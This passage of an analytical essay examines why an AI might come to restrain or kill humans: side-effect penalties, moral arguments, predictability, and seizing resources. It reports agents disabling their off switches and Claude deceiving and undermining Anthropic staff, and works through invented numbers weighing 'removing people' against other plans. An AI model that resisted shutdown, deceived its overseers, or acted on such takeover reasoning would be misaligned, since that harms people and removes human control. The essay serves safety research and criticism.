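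The controller made people predictable by regulating them. An empty office would have had the lowest bill and the steadiest consumption, but the controller could only change prices. It still found one unwelcome solution, which was to push consumption into a tall peak just before the expensive hours. This was good for the building's bill but would be bad for the grid if many buildings did it. Arnold and colleagues point out that their reward did not account for the grid and that they could change the reward.

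Later work tries instead to make the machine predictable to people. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make the movements of robots and self-driving cars easier to anticipate. It penalises the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next state given the ones before it. SMiRL measures how widely states vary over time, and the two measures can disagree. A man who spends every day at the office and every night at home has a location entropy of 1 bit if the model ignores the clock, but an entropy rate of zero. An agent using the SMiRL measure would benefit from keeping him in one place, while an agent using the entropy rate could leave him alone as long as he kept to his routine. The second agent would still have a reason to avoid people without routines, or to give them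 one.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

An AI can also acquire a dislike of change from a safety measure. A robot carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but nobody can list everything it shouldn't break. So some researchers subtract a general penalty for altering the world. The agent's reward becomes

r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from a comparison state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose s′, and the obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent was switched on.

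Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed the problem with that choice in a small grid world. The agent has to reach a goal square in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish one square further each time the agent acts. A hungry person at the end of the belt eats the sushi if it arrives. The agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

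Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring change by *relative reachability*. This measure identifies which states the agent could reach from the comparison state but can no longer reach from the current one, and averages the loss over all states. In a simplified version of the restaurant, the dish can be on the belt, off the belt or eaten. At the start, all three states are reachable. Once the person has eaten, only "eaten" is reachable, so the penalty is 2/3. Taking the dish off the belt carries no penalty, because the agent can put it back. Compared with the starting state, the person's eating counts as a loss, and the agent avoids the penalty by taking the food away. Because its objective penalises change, the agent stops an event it did not cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

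The remedy is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The person would have eaten then too, so the meal adds no penalty.

| Comparison state | Penalty if the person eats | Penalty if the agent removes the dish |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | 2/3 | 0 |
| The world had the agent done nothing, counting only lost options | 0 | 0 |
| The world had the agent done nothing, counting any difference | 0 | 2/3 |

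In the experiment, a score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant interference. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the sushi alone. Penalising changes from the starting state lowered the score to 0, whether the penalty used relative reachability or a related measure of how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. With either measure, the score was close to 1 when the comparison was with inaction instead. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the exact starting state, caused no interference, but only because returning was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

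A powerful AI with the faulty comparison would be penalized for much of ordinary human life, since people eat, build, have children and die, and much of this can't be undone. But it would also be penalized for killing everyone, which can't be undone either and would make every future with living people in it unreachable. The penalty would therefore give the AI more reason to restrain people than to kill them.

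Penalizing an agent for departures from what would have happened without it can create something closer to a motive for killing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase that would break when it reached the end of a conveyor belt, and rewarded the agent for taking it off. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because an unbroken vase differed from what would have happened without the agent. By the same logic, a medical AI that cured a dying patient would be penalized for as long as the patient lived. The researchers removed this incentive by comparing each action only with what would have happened if the agent had skipped that action. Saving the vase then counts as a change only once, when the agent rescues it.

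Even the improved penalty depends on a sensible definition of doing nothing. For an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it. Correcting one incentive can also expose another. When Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent the chance to disable its own off switch, some penalties measured from inaction led it to do so, while none of those measured from the starting state did.

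### From grid squares to powerful systems

The incentives found in these experiments should carry over to more intelligent agents better than the behaviour does. The sushi agent interferes because of the comparison state used in its penalty, and a more intelligent agent with the same penalty would have the same incentive and more ways to act on it. These tasks are therefore good evidence that an AI could end up with a reason to interfere with people even if it isn't hostile and its designers didn't intend it.

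These results are poor evidence of how an AI would weigh this reason against others. Knocking the sushi off the belt took no extra steps, so even a tiny penalty was enough to make the agent do it, whereas removing humanity would take much more effort.

It is also unclear why anyone would give a powerful AI such a goal on a global scale. Exact relative reachability takes too much computation for anything much larger than a grid world, and Krakovna and colleagues relied on a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Berseth and colleagues left minimising surprise over long periods as an open problem. In the pricing study, too much weight on stability made the controller worse at its job, which would give an engineer a reason to keep the weight small. These experiments rewarded stability on purpose, so we can't infer from them how likely an AI is to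 pick up such a goal by accident.

None of these studies let an agent choose among several ways to make its neighbours predictable, such as fencing them in, paying them to keep a timetable or eliminating them. A more relevant experiment would offer that choice, give each option its own drawbacks and allow the neighbours to resist.

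## An AI that judges humanity harmful

An AI could also want people gone because it had moral goals and concluded that humanity stood in their way. It might care about suffering and notice how much humans suffer, or care about animals and notice how humans treat them. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone would not give an AI such goals, so its training would have to make it care about right and wrong in some form. Developers try to give AIs moral values, so this motive is less far-fetched than an arbitrary one such as a love of symmetry.

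Every argument for this motive needs an extra premise to get from "humans live badly" or "humans do harm" to "humans should be killed". Most people who make these arguments leave that premise out or reject it.

### Lives not worth living

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that surpasses humans in moral reasoning as well as everything else. It is benevolent and respects the values people gave it. It reasons roughly as follows:

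1. People want as much happiness as possible for all beings that can feel.
2. Living creatures almost never have more good experiences than bad ones. Evolution has hidden this from them by giving them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to stay alive.
3. Suffering is more urgent than happiness. People half recognise this, since they would sooner help someone in pain than make a contented person happier. Minimising suffering is therefore an even higher human value than maximising happiness.
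4. Nobody suffers from not existing.
5. It is therefore in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth not to exist.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment. He gives it no probability, claims only that it involves no contradiction, and allows that step 2 might be false. *Anti-natalism* is the view that coming into existence is bad, at least for humans. Its supporters generally want people to stop having children and do not call for anyone's death. Metzinger's AI might only try to persuade people to let humanity end peacefully. He predicts that people would immediately declare war on it. The AI might then have a reason to kill them, but it would be to protect its project (S in the comparison) rather than to prevent their suffering.

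For the AI to kill people because they suffer, it would also have to believe that only suffering matters and that any means of reducing it is acceptable. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected to this kind of view in his 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*, a response to Karl Popper's proposal to aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought this would obviously be wicked. He admitted that Popper also had principles against tyranny and intolerance, which a "benevolent world-exploder" might violate. But he thought that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen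 if everyone were dead.

Philosophers often use this world-destruction argument to defend traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering. Knutsson (2017) replies that traditional utilitarianism is just as vulnerable to it, because it could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. The made-up totals below show how both theories can imply that killing is right.

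| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live on | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| The AI kills everyone and replaces no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI kills everyone and creates new beings | 60 | 20 | 40 |

An AI that only minimised suffering would choose the empty world and rate replacement worst, while a traditional utilitarian AI would reverse that ranking. Both choices would kill everyone now alive. An AI that recognised a right not to be killed would let people live, whatever the total happiness or suffering.

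Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, gives practical reasons why killing humanity might not reduce suffering. More wild animals would live in the space people left, many of them would have short, painful lives, and no people would be left to help them. If all sentient life died, it could evolve again. But he also notes that extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering to other planets. Most of his reasons against killing humanity apply less to a superintelligence than to a human killer, because a superintelligence could stay and look after the animals itself.

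But an AI that capable could also relieve human suffering. Metzinger suggests it might redesign human brains so that people's lives became good on balance. An AI that cared only about suffering would still prefer painless extinction if the redesigned people would suffer at all. But an AI that also gave much weight to something else, such as people's wish to live, would usually prefer redesign.

In *A reply to Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. Its builders have to decide what "ethics" means, and their decisions shape the AI's conclusions. An AI that inferred people's values from their choices would never conclude that people were biased. One that worked out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent might reach Metzinger's conclusion or a different one, depending on how it resolved their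 inconsistencies. Gloor also objects that the scenario is based only on how life feels, and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. If he is right, becoming wiser would not by itself make an AI pessimistic about human life, but its builders could make it pessimistic by mistake.

### Harm to animals and nature

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that an AI might take moral ideas to extremes and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction. He mentions this in a single sentence, next to the possibility that an AI might think it is in a video game where it has to defeat all the other players. He claims that training is unpredictable enough for a few systems to end up with coherent, destructive goals, but he rejects the view that AIs will inevitably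 or even probably turn against people.

Anthropic's main precaution is to train its AI, Claude, on a "constitution" that explains values and the reasons for them. Its researchers also examine the network's internal workings for signs of deception or power-seeking. Amodei expects a good character to carry over to new situations better than a list of rules would. But in one laboratory experiment he describes, Claude was given training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived and undermined the company's employees because it believed it should resist evil people. This is very far from killing anyone, but it shows that an AI with moral convictions can act on them against people.

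The factual premise is plausible. Knutsson reports that two experts rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7 but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8. Both gave beef cattle positive scores. These ratings are only judgement calls, but an AI could reasonably conclude, as many people already do, that humans cause a great deal of animal suffering.

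Those people don't want to exterminate humanity, because they don't believe that killing every human is a permissible and necessary way to stop the harm. The AI would have to believe that it is. Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. But the officer may shoot only the attacker, and only if nothing milder will work. Killing everyone would include infants and vegetarians, who aren't killing chickens, and an AI powerful enough to do it could close the farms instead. Killing people over past extinctions would be punishment, since it wouldn't bring the species back, and most of the people killed would have had nothing to do with the extinctions.

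The AI's motive also depends on what it values in nature. If it cares about animal suffering, an Earth without people might be worse, because wild animals would still starve and fall ill, perhaps in greater numbers. If it cares about species and wild places, it would gain more from removing people, but it could get much of the same benefit by limiting where people live and what they hunt.

### Better successors

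An AI might object to people only because something better could use their resources. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should arrange its own extinction for this reason. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and that human failings such as cruelty and ageing will be fairly easy to leave out. Under what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, people today should make later generations much better off if they can do so while giving up relatively little themselves, even if this changes who will exist. Since land, energy and materials are limited, he concludes that they should go to artificial beings with better lives.

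Shiller defends the principle by arguing that most people already think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit today, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that decision. He sees no clear basis for saying that we have a reason to avoid making the future worse but no reason to make it better.

Shiller imagines humanity being replaced gradually, by people having artificial children or by each human generation being much smaller than the last. He says that he is not justifying replacement by force or calling for suicide. His principle applies only if people now alive lose little, which rules out a massacre. His argument would give an AI a motive for murder only if the AI also believed that it may kill a person to make room for a better life.

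Shiller expects improving humans to be harder than designing new beings from scratch, and points out that improved humans would still need food and space. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial beings could be more diverse, and that a few small human communities could remain. An AI that accepted these arguments would leave some people alive. It would also have reason to distrust its own judgement. Shiller compares people's attachment to their own species with other biases in favour of one's own group, and an AI might have a similar bias towards artificial beings.

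He accepts that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny, for example, that anyone will ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious. An AI unsure of this would risk replacing people with machines that feel nothing.

The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton has a reputation for welcoming human extinction. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore repeats remarks Sutton made to the Wall Street Journal, including that extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back". That remark is conditional, and the headline goes well beyond it.

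In his interview with Patel, Sutton called succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable. He gave four reasons: nobody is in a position to decide for all of humanity, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel answered that kinship is little comfort, since the Nazis were human too. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton also urges people to embrace AI with courage and pride, and opposes centralised control based on fear.

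None of this calls for killing people. Sutton also told Patel that it was very important for any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But if his four reasons are right, AIs will gain power whether or not people agree, so it is unclear how this could be guaranteed.

### When the AI might be wrong

An AI that judged humanity harmful might still doubt its judgement. Suppose it is 80% sure that human lives are bad on balance, and that extinction would be worth 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. Killing everyone now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so doubt alone would not stop it. But suppose the AI could settle the question by studying people for ten years, and that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years. Waiting would lose only about 0.1% of the gain and would avoid killing everyone by mistake, so its expected value is almost 8.

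The AI would therefore do better to wait, as long as it could still act later and had more to learn. It would have less reason to wait if people might use the time to build a rival AI, and none if it was already certain.

People often object to extinction because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. This argument would not persuade an AI that thought those lives would be bad, since a larger number would give it more reason to prevent them. A right not to be killed would protect people better, because it does not depend on the AI's estimate of how good their lives are.

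### Understanding people and caring what they want

One objection is that a mind clever enough to defeat humanity could not be foolish enough to think that killing people was kind. Richard Loosemore makes this objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) to a similar scenario, in which an AI told to maximise happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He thinks it is inconsistent to call an AI superintelligent if it believes that benevolence could mean doing something to people violently against their will.

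Loosemore argues that any advanced AI would know it can make mistakes. Its abstract concepts would be imprecise, its probabilities would contain errors, and it would sometimes have to cut its reasoning short. If its programmers told it that the jars were not what they had meant by happiness, it should suspect that its reasoning had gone wrong. The scenario makes sense only if the AI replies "I don't care". He thinks no coherent mind could know it was fallible and still treat its conclusions as beyond question.

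Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of this objection in a 2011 paper, which Loosemore quotes. An AI will correct its code only if something in the code causes it to, but Yudkowsky said that people imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. The AI could understand exactly what its programmers meant and not care, much as a tax evader can understand the purpose of a tax. Knowing that it was fallible would give it a reason to check whether its plan would achieve its goal, but no reason to adopt a different goal.

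This is a good reply if the AI has the wrong goal. It works less well if the AI really wants to find out what is good for people by their own standards, as Metzinger's AI is supposed to, because their protests are then evidence about what is good for them. Billions of people pleading to live should make the AI doubt its conclusion, unless it dismisses their pleas as existence bias. Its conclusion then depends on whether it is right about that bias.

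Programmers could require the AI to check with them before acting, but the effect would depend on how they specified this. Yudkowsky warned that an AI trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult them first would do that without asking. A strict rule against acting without permission would forbid the rewiring, whereas a goal of maximising approval would encourage it.

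Loosemore expected safe AIs to resemble human minds, which weigh many considerations together instead of reasoning rigidly from one goal. He noted that about seven billion such minds existed, but no human-level AIs of the rigid kind. Amodei agrees that current AIs are not fixated on a single narrow goal. But minds that weigh many considerations can still do terrible things for an idea. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whom Amodei mentions, surely understood that his victims wanted to live, but he sent bombs to these strangers because he hated technology.

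## Making the world predictable as a means to other goals

An AI could find people a nuisance because they act unpredictably, even if it didn't value order for its own sake or hold anything against humanity. Its plan might fail because a strike delays a shipment of parts or a farmer's digger cuts a cable. If the AI wanted a more predictable world for this reason, predictability would be an instrumental goal, useful whether its final goal was to calculate pi or to make paperclips.

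In his 2016 blog post *Simplifying the environment*, Kaj Sotala proposed adding more predictable surroundings to the list of goals that very different agents would share. He argued that surroundings are harder to predict when they have more interacting parts. Go, for example, is harder than chess because it has more possible moves and because a single stone can change the whole game in ways that are hard to foresee. An agent that simplified its surroundings could plan with less computation, so Sotala thought this goal might be a form of two already on Bostrom's list, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources.

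Suppose an AI is planning around 20 people, each of whom might do one of two things. It has to consider 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If ten people left, it would have to consider only 1,024. The number would also fall to 1,024 if those ten stayed but followed a rule that let the AI predict what each would do.

Most of Sotala's examples come from human life. Programmers hide the details of lower-level code so they can think about fewer things at once. People construct buildings with steady indoor conditions, and they buy insurance even when they expect to lose money on it. His one example of an AI doing this was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he described as giving up points for a simpler position. When a reader asked whether anyone had observed this, Sotala said he had seen people give it as the reason AlphaGo tended to win by narrow margins, but he had no source he could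 formally cite. Narrow wins would be weak evidence anyway, because a program designed only to win would give up spare points to reduce its risk of losing, even if the simpler position took just as long to analyse.

The same reader thought that risk aversion could explain the insurance, and that the goal itself might be part of a more general drive for efficiency. Sotala accepted these as good points. They don't make the motive less real, but they suggest that an AI would simplify its surroundings only when doing so was efficient. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds a related bias towards choices that leave less to chance, but an AI can make such choices without removing anyone.

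### Drinking glasses and dinner times

The idea is older than the debate about superintelligence. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) pointed out that people have created much of the regularity they take to be natural, in order to make learning and planning easier. *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) suggested that artificial agents could do the same. An agent that stays in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities as well as look for existing ones. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made a similar point about animals and people in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*. No creature can be designed to do every task well, so one that can redesign its environment has an advantage over one that can only adapt to it.

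In 1995, Hammond, Converse and Grass listed several kinds of stability in a passage that Sotala quotes at length. *Stability of location* means keeping things where one expects to find them, such as returning drinking glasses to the same shelf after every wash. *Stability of schedule* means doing things at fixed times, such as eating dinner at the same hour, so that the agent has some fixed points it doesn't need to reason about. *Stability of resource availability* means keeping supplies topped up, ideally so well that the agent never has to check whether it has what a plan requires.

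None of these habits involves getting rid of anyone, and some depend on other people. A regular meeting makes the week more predictable only if the others turn up. But these are the habits of people who share homes and offices, and people are less considerate elsewhere. Farmers make their fields predictable by killing weeds and insects, partly because they can't negotiate with them. An AI could negotiate with people, or impose terms on them, so it would have more alternatives to killing than a farmer does.

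### A plan with 20 steps

Suppose an AI has a plan with 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and people have a 2% chance of accidentally disrupting each step. If the disruptions are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. People would accidentally ruin the plan about a third of the time, so the AI has a good reason to keep them from disrupting it.

An AI could remove the sources of unpredictability that threaten its plan. It could also protect the plan from them, for instance by keeping spare parts and repeating any step that fails. Or it could act where there are no people, such as in a desert or on the Moon. The table compares these options using invented numbers.

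| What the AI does | Chance that the plan succeeds | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on regardless | 67% | None |
| Repeats each failed step once | 99.2% | About 0.4 steps per plan |
| Moves to an empty place first, in five steps that people could still disrupt | 90% | Five steps, once |
| Removes people first | Whatever the chance is that the removal succeeds | The whole removal, once |

Buffering works so well because a step fails only if people disrupt it twice, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Assuming that a failed attempt at removal would ruin the plan, removal would be better only if it had more than a 99.2% chance of success. Suppose removal takes ten steps, and people have a 10% chance of stopping each one, since they would resist once they noticed. It would succeed about 35% of the time. If the AI could retry each step once with the same odds, removal would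 succeed about 90% of the time, which is still worse than buffering the original plan.

The buffering figure is too high if whatever disrupts a step is also likely to disrupt the second attempt. If half of the second attempts fail, the buffered plan succeeds only 82% of the time, and moving away becomes the better choice. People deliberately trying to stop the AI would be even harder to plan around.

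A long-lived AI would have many plans, and removing people once would protect all of them. The attack would still need the same odds of success, because a failure could ruin all of those plans too. But the number of plans does affect whether attacking saves effort. After 25 plans, the AI would have spent about ten extra steps on repeats, as many as the attack would have taken. Moving away takes only five steps, fewer than the AI would have spent on repeats after 13 plans. In this example, moving away gives the AI the same lasting freedom from disturbance as killing everyone, with less work and nobody fighting back.

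A more capable AI would be better both at killing people and at planning around them. Buffering reduces S, the gain in safety that removing people could still provide. With the numbers in the table, removing people could improve the buffered plan's chance of success by at most 0.8 percentage points. That might be enough to motivate an AI that was sure it could remove people, gave their lives no weight, and had no other use for them.

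### Destruction can make planning harder

The example also assumes that a world without people would be more predictable. Sotala doubted this. An AI that had learned from human research would understand the world as it is, but if it destroyed much of that world, it would have to work in conditions nobody had studied. He also noted that people often simplify their surroundings by adding something to them, such as a house or an insurance contract.

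The AI in the 20-step plan may rely on power stations, ports and spare parts, and therefore on the people who run and make them. If losing their work added more than a 2% chance of failure to each step, removing them would make the plan less likely to succeed, even if the removal itself went perfectly. An AI with its own robots and factories would have less to lose, but it would still have to predict how dams, chemical plants and forests behave once nobody is looking after them. It couldn't practise this on the real Earth. Sotala thought that any reasonably complex task would take a lot of trial and error, since both people and AIs need many games to become good at something as simple as Go.

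An agent facing rivals might even want a more complicated world. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game, hoping their opponent will make a mistake. An AI that could handle complexity better than its competitors would have the same incentive. But Sotala thought the world was already so complicated that even a superintelligence would struggle to make a takeover plan work reliably. He expected such an AI to complicate only the parts of its plan that an opponent might otherwise predict and block.

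He also saw a possible defence in this, which he called "active honeypots". People could set up arrangements that made their response to a takeover much harder to model. An AI might have to eliminate those arrangements before carrying out its plan, which would warn people that something was wrong. The defence would fail against an AI whose plan worked however people responded. By making people less predictable, it would also strengthen the motive Sotala described, though only for an AI that was already planning a takeover.

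### People as something to learn from

A speculative essay, *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, starts from a similar idea about intelligence and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that understanding the world better makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Like Schmidhuber, it treats learning as compression, so a superintelligence would need new data with undiscovered patterns to keep learning. Its own simulations couldn't supply such data, because they would only work out the consequences of what it already knew. The data would have to come from outside, but most of the universe is empty space, stars and gas planets. The essay concludes that the AI should preserve humanity because it is the richest known source of such data.

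Musk hoped for an AI that was curious for its own sake, but the AI in the essay might care only about paperclips. It studies people because something it learns from human civilisation might help it defeat a rival it may one day meet from another part of the universe, such as an AI that makes screwdrivers. A machine that reveals its own seeds would satisfy a curious AI, but this one would have no use for it because it would learn nothing about rivals. Yudkowsky's objection to Schmidhuber therefore doesn't apply to this argument.

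The essay ranks this goal below self-preservation, so the goal protects people only while they pose no threat to the AI. The essay predicts that the AI would interfere with people as little as possible, because interference would spoil what it was studying. After copying itself across the internet, the AI would stay quiet, build its industry away from Earth and leave something behind to observe people, who might never find out that it had escaped.

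The author's evidence is that humans have become more careful with complex things as they have become more powerful. For example, they protect the Nicobar islanders from outside contact and sterilise probes before sending them to Mars. The probes support the argument better than the islanders do, because contamination would make it harder to tell whether any life found on Mars was native, while the islanders have a claim to be left alone whether or not anyone wants to study them. As a better test, the author suggests looking for signs that AI models prefer complexity.

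One reader asked how likely it was that happy, free humans would give an AI more to learn from than any other arrangement of molecules. An AI might learn more from people it forced to toil in "creativity salt mines", or from a species it had engineered to be complex but more obedient. It might even build some chaotic machine instead of using living things. The author answered that this would contaminate the data, much as a language model learns less when its training text comes from other language models.

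This is a reasonable answer to forced labour, since people who produce whatever the AI asks for would partly reflect what it already believed. It is also a partial answer to the chaotic machine, whose output could be endlessly surprising without containing any pattern worth knowing. It is a weaker answer to the engineered species. Once the AI released such creatures and stopped interfering, they would develop in ways it hadn't chosen, and within a few generations they could be as informative as humans. It is also unclear whether an AI preparing to meet a screwdriver maker needs uncontaminated data about humans in particular. A species it had designed to resemble the rival might teach it more.

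The essay points out that even a small chance of learning something decisive could be worth a lot if a whole universe were at stake. But the same reasoning applies to every other use of the Earth. Turning the planet into telescopes or weapons would also improve the AI's chances against a rival, perhaps by more. And because learning is only a means here, its value falls as the AI runs out of useful things to learn from people. Once it has run out, contamination no longer matters either. The argument still gives the AI a reason to postpone killing anyone, because whatever it hasn't yet learned from people would be lost with them. This raises V in the comparison, but probably not forever.

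### Many values or one

A different argument for variety concerns the values inside an agent. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) says that evolution has given living things many separate mechanisms for deciding what to do, rather than a single goal to work from. He calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because each stands in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

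These mechanisms often conflict, as when someone on a diet wants to eat. Heylighen thinks the conflict is useful. Someone whose curiosity outweighs their fear may approach a clearing, then hear a twig crack, become more afraid than curious, and run. Competing values also limit one another, which prevents extreme solutions. He expects any truly intelligent AI to need a similar mixture, and thinks that forcing one to care only about paperclips would make it less creative, even at making paperclips.

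Heylighen's other reason is the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to matter. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the possibilities in the real world are unlimited. An agent therefore needs values to determine what is relevant before it starts to reason. Heylighen applies this to an AI that wants to eliminate every possible obstacle to its plans. Besides every human, it would have to deal with hurricanes, nesting birds, software bugs and termites. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, the metal could rust, and if it replaced the metal with concrete, the concrete could rot. No agent could finish this task, so he considers it "astronomically implausible" that an AI would exterminate humanity on the way to such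 a goal.

That goes too far, because an AI needn't eliminate every obstacle to find it worthwhile to eliminate one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, and people drain swamps to get rid of mosquitoes without first planning for meteorites. But Heylighen's list does weaken the case for removing people for the sake of predictability. An AI that still had to cope with hurricanes and rust would need spare parts and backup plans anyway, and many of these would also protect it against accidents caused by people.

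Having many values would not by itself make an AI spare people. It could weigh paperclips, symmetry and pi against one another and give no weight to human lives. Heylighen thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, avoid this because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He argues that people usually write what their readers find morally acceptable. If such a model were asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would not suggest using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible answer. But people have also written *R.U.R.* and many approving accounts of conquest, so learning from human text doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt the better values in it.

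Heylighen makes an exception for AIs that can copy themselves without human help. He says today's models have no inner drive to survive or grow because developers select them for being useful to people. If AIs could reproduce and their copies varied, selection would instead favour whichever ones spread fastest. These AIs could come to value their own growth and might start competing with people for electricity.

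## Removing humans for their resources or as a threat

An AI would have a reason to compete with people for electricity if more electricity would help it achieve its goal, even if it didn't value its own growth. More electricity would help with most ambitious goals. The standard argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone starts from this point, and it doesn't require the AI to love order, condemn humanity or mind that people are unpredictable.

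The argument builds on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 claim that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have "basic AI drives", such as collecting resources, unless something explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed this idea into instrumental convergence and wrote in a footnote that "human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Nate Soares collected the usual arguments in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, and he and Yudkowsky made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book.

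Critics dispute how many goals the claim holds for, and even its supporters don't always conclude that people would die. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs trained by trial and error will probably end up with aims nobody intended, and that controlling the whole world would help with almost any of them. But he calls the result "defeat", which people could survive.

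These goals could lead to human deaths in three ways. An AI might use up the matter and energy that people are made of or depend on. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off or building a rival AI. Or its factories and power stations might multiply until nobody could live on Earth.

### A region the AI doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how an AI could come to remove humans for their resources. It responds to the view that an AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that resources are too abundant for powerful AIs to bother with ours.

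The model works like this:

1. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. People live in one of them.
2. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it sends there.
3. Each action changes the state of its region, and may use up resources or produce new ones.
4. When the agent stops, it gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores. It chooses the plan with the highest total.

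The agent is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever happens there. It then acts there only to gain resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it relies on and also produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later replace that energy.

Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. The main theorem is that if a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from this region. A plan that takes nothing scores at most u elsewhere, and this region adds the same amount to the score whether or not the agent takes from it, so the plan that uses the cheap lunch has a higher total score.

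Another theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's own score can vary by at most Δu, the agent will take resources from it whenever doing so would bring the score elsewhere above u + Δu.

Suppose an agent starts with 20 units of resources and can turn each unit into one paperclip outside the region. The numbers are invented.

| The region | Paperclips if the agent takes it | Value if the agent leaves it alone | Best choice |
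|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 3 units to take and yields 10 | 20 − 3 + 10 = 27 | 20 | Take it |
| Costs 12 units to take and yields 10 | 20 − 12 + 10 = 18 | 20 | Leave it |
| Costs 3 and yields 10, but the agent values it untouched as much as 4 paperclips | 27 | 24 | Take it |
| Costs 3 and yields 10, but the agent values it untouched as much as 8 paperclips | 27 | 28 | Leave it |

The example also shows what is wrong with Tipler's argument. If taking an asteroid uses 5 units of resources and yields 1,000, an indifferent agent still does best to take both the asteroid and the region. If it couldn't take both at once, it might start with the asteroid, but it would take the region later. So anyone who expects the AI to leave people alone because space has more to offer must also argue that taking their region would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible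 because the Earth's surface is so rich in energy.

However, the theorem shows only that the agent would take something from the region, which is compatible with everyone there staying alive. Suppose the region that takes 3 units to seize and yields 10 has two parts. The empty part takes 1 unit to seize and yields 9, while the part where people live takes 2, because they defend it, and yields 1. Seizing the whole region gains 7 units, but seizing only the empty part gains 8, so the agent would do best to leave the inhabited part alone.

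Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe in which the agent strips a region almost completely. The regions are rows of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip one. If enough bits elsewhere still need flipping, it burns all the bits in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one. It also changes the regions it cares about, flipping or burning nearly every zero in them. But in this universe every bit is equally easy to burn, and the agent meets no resistance.

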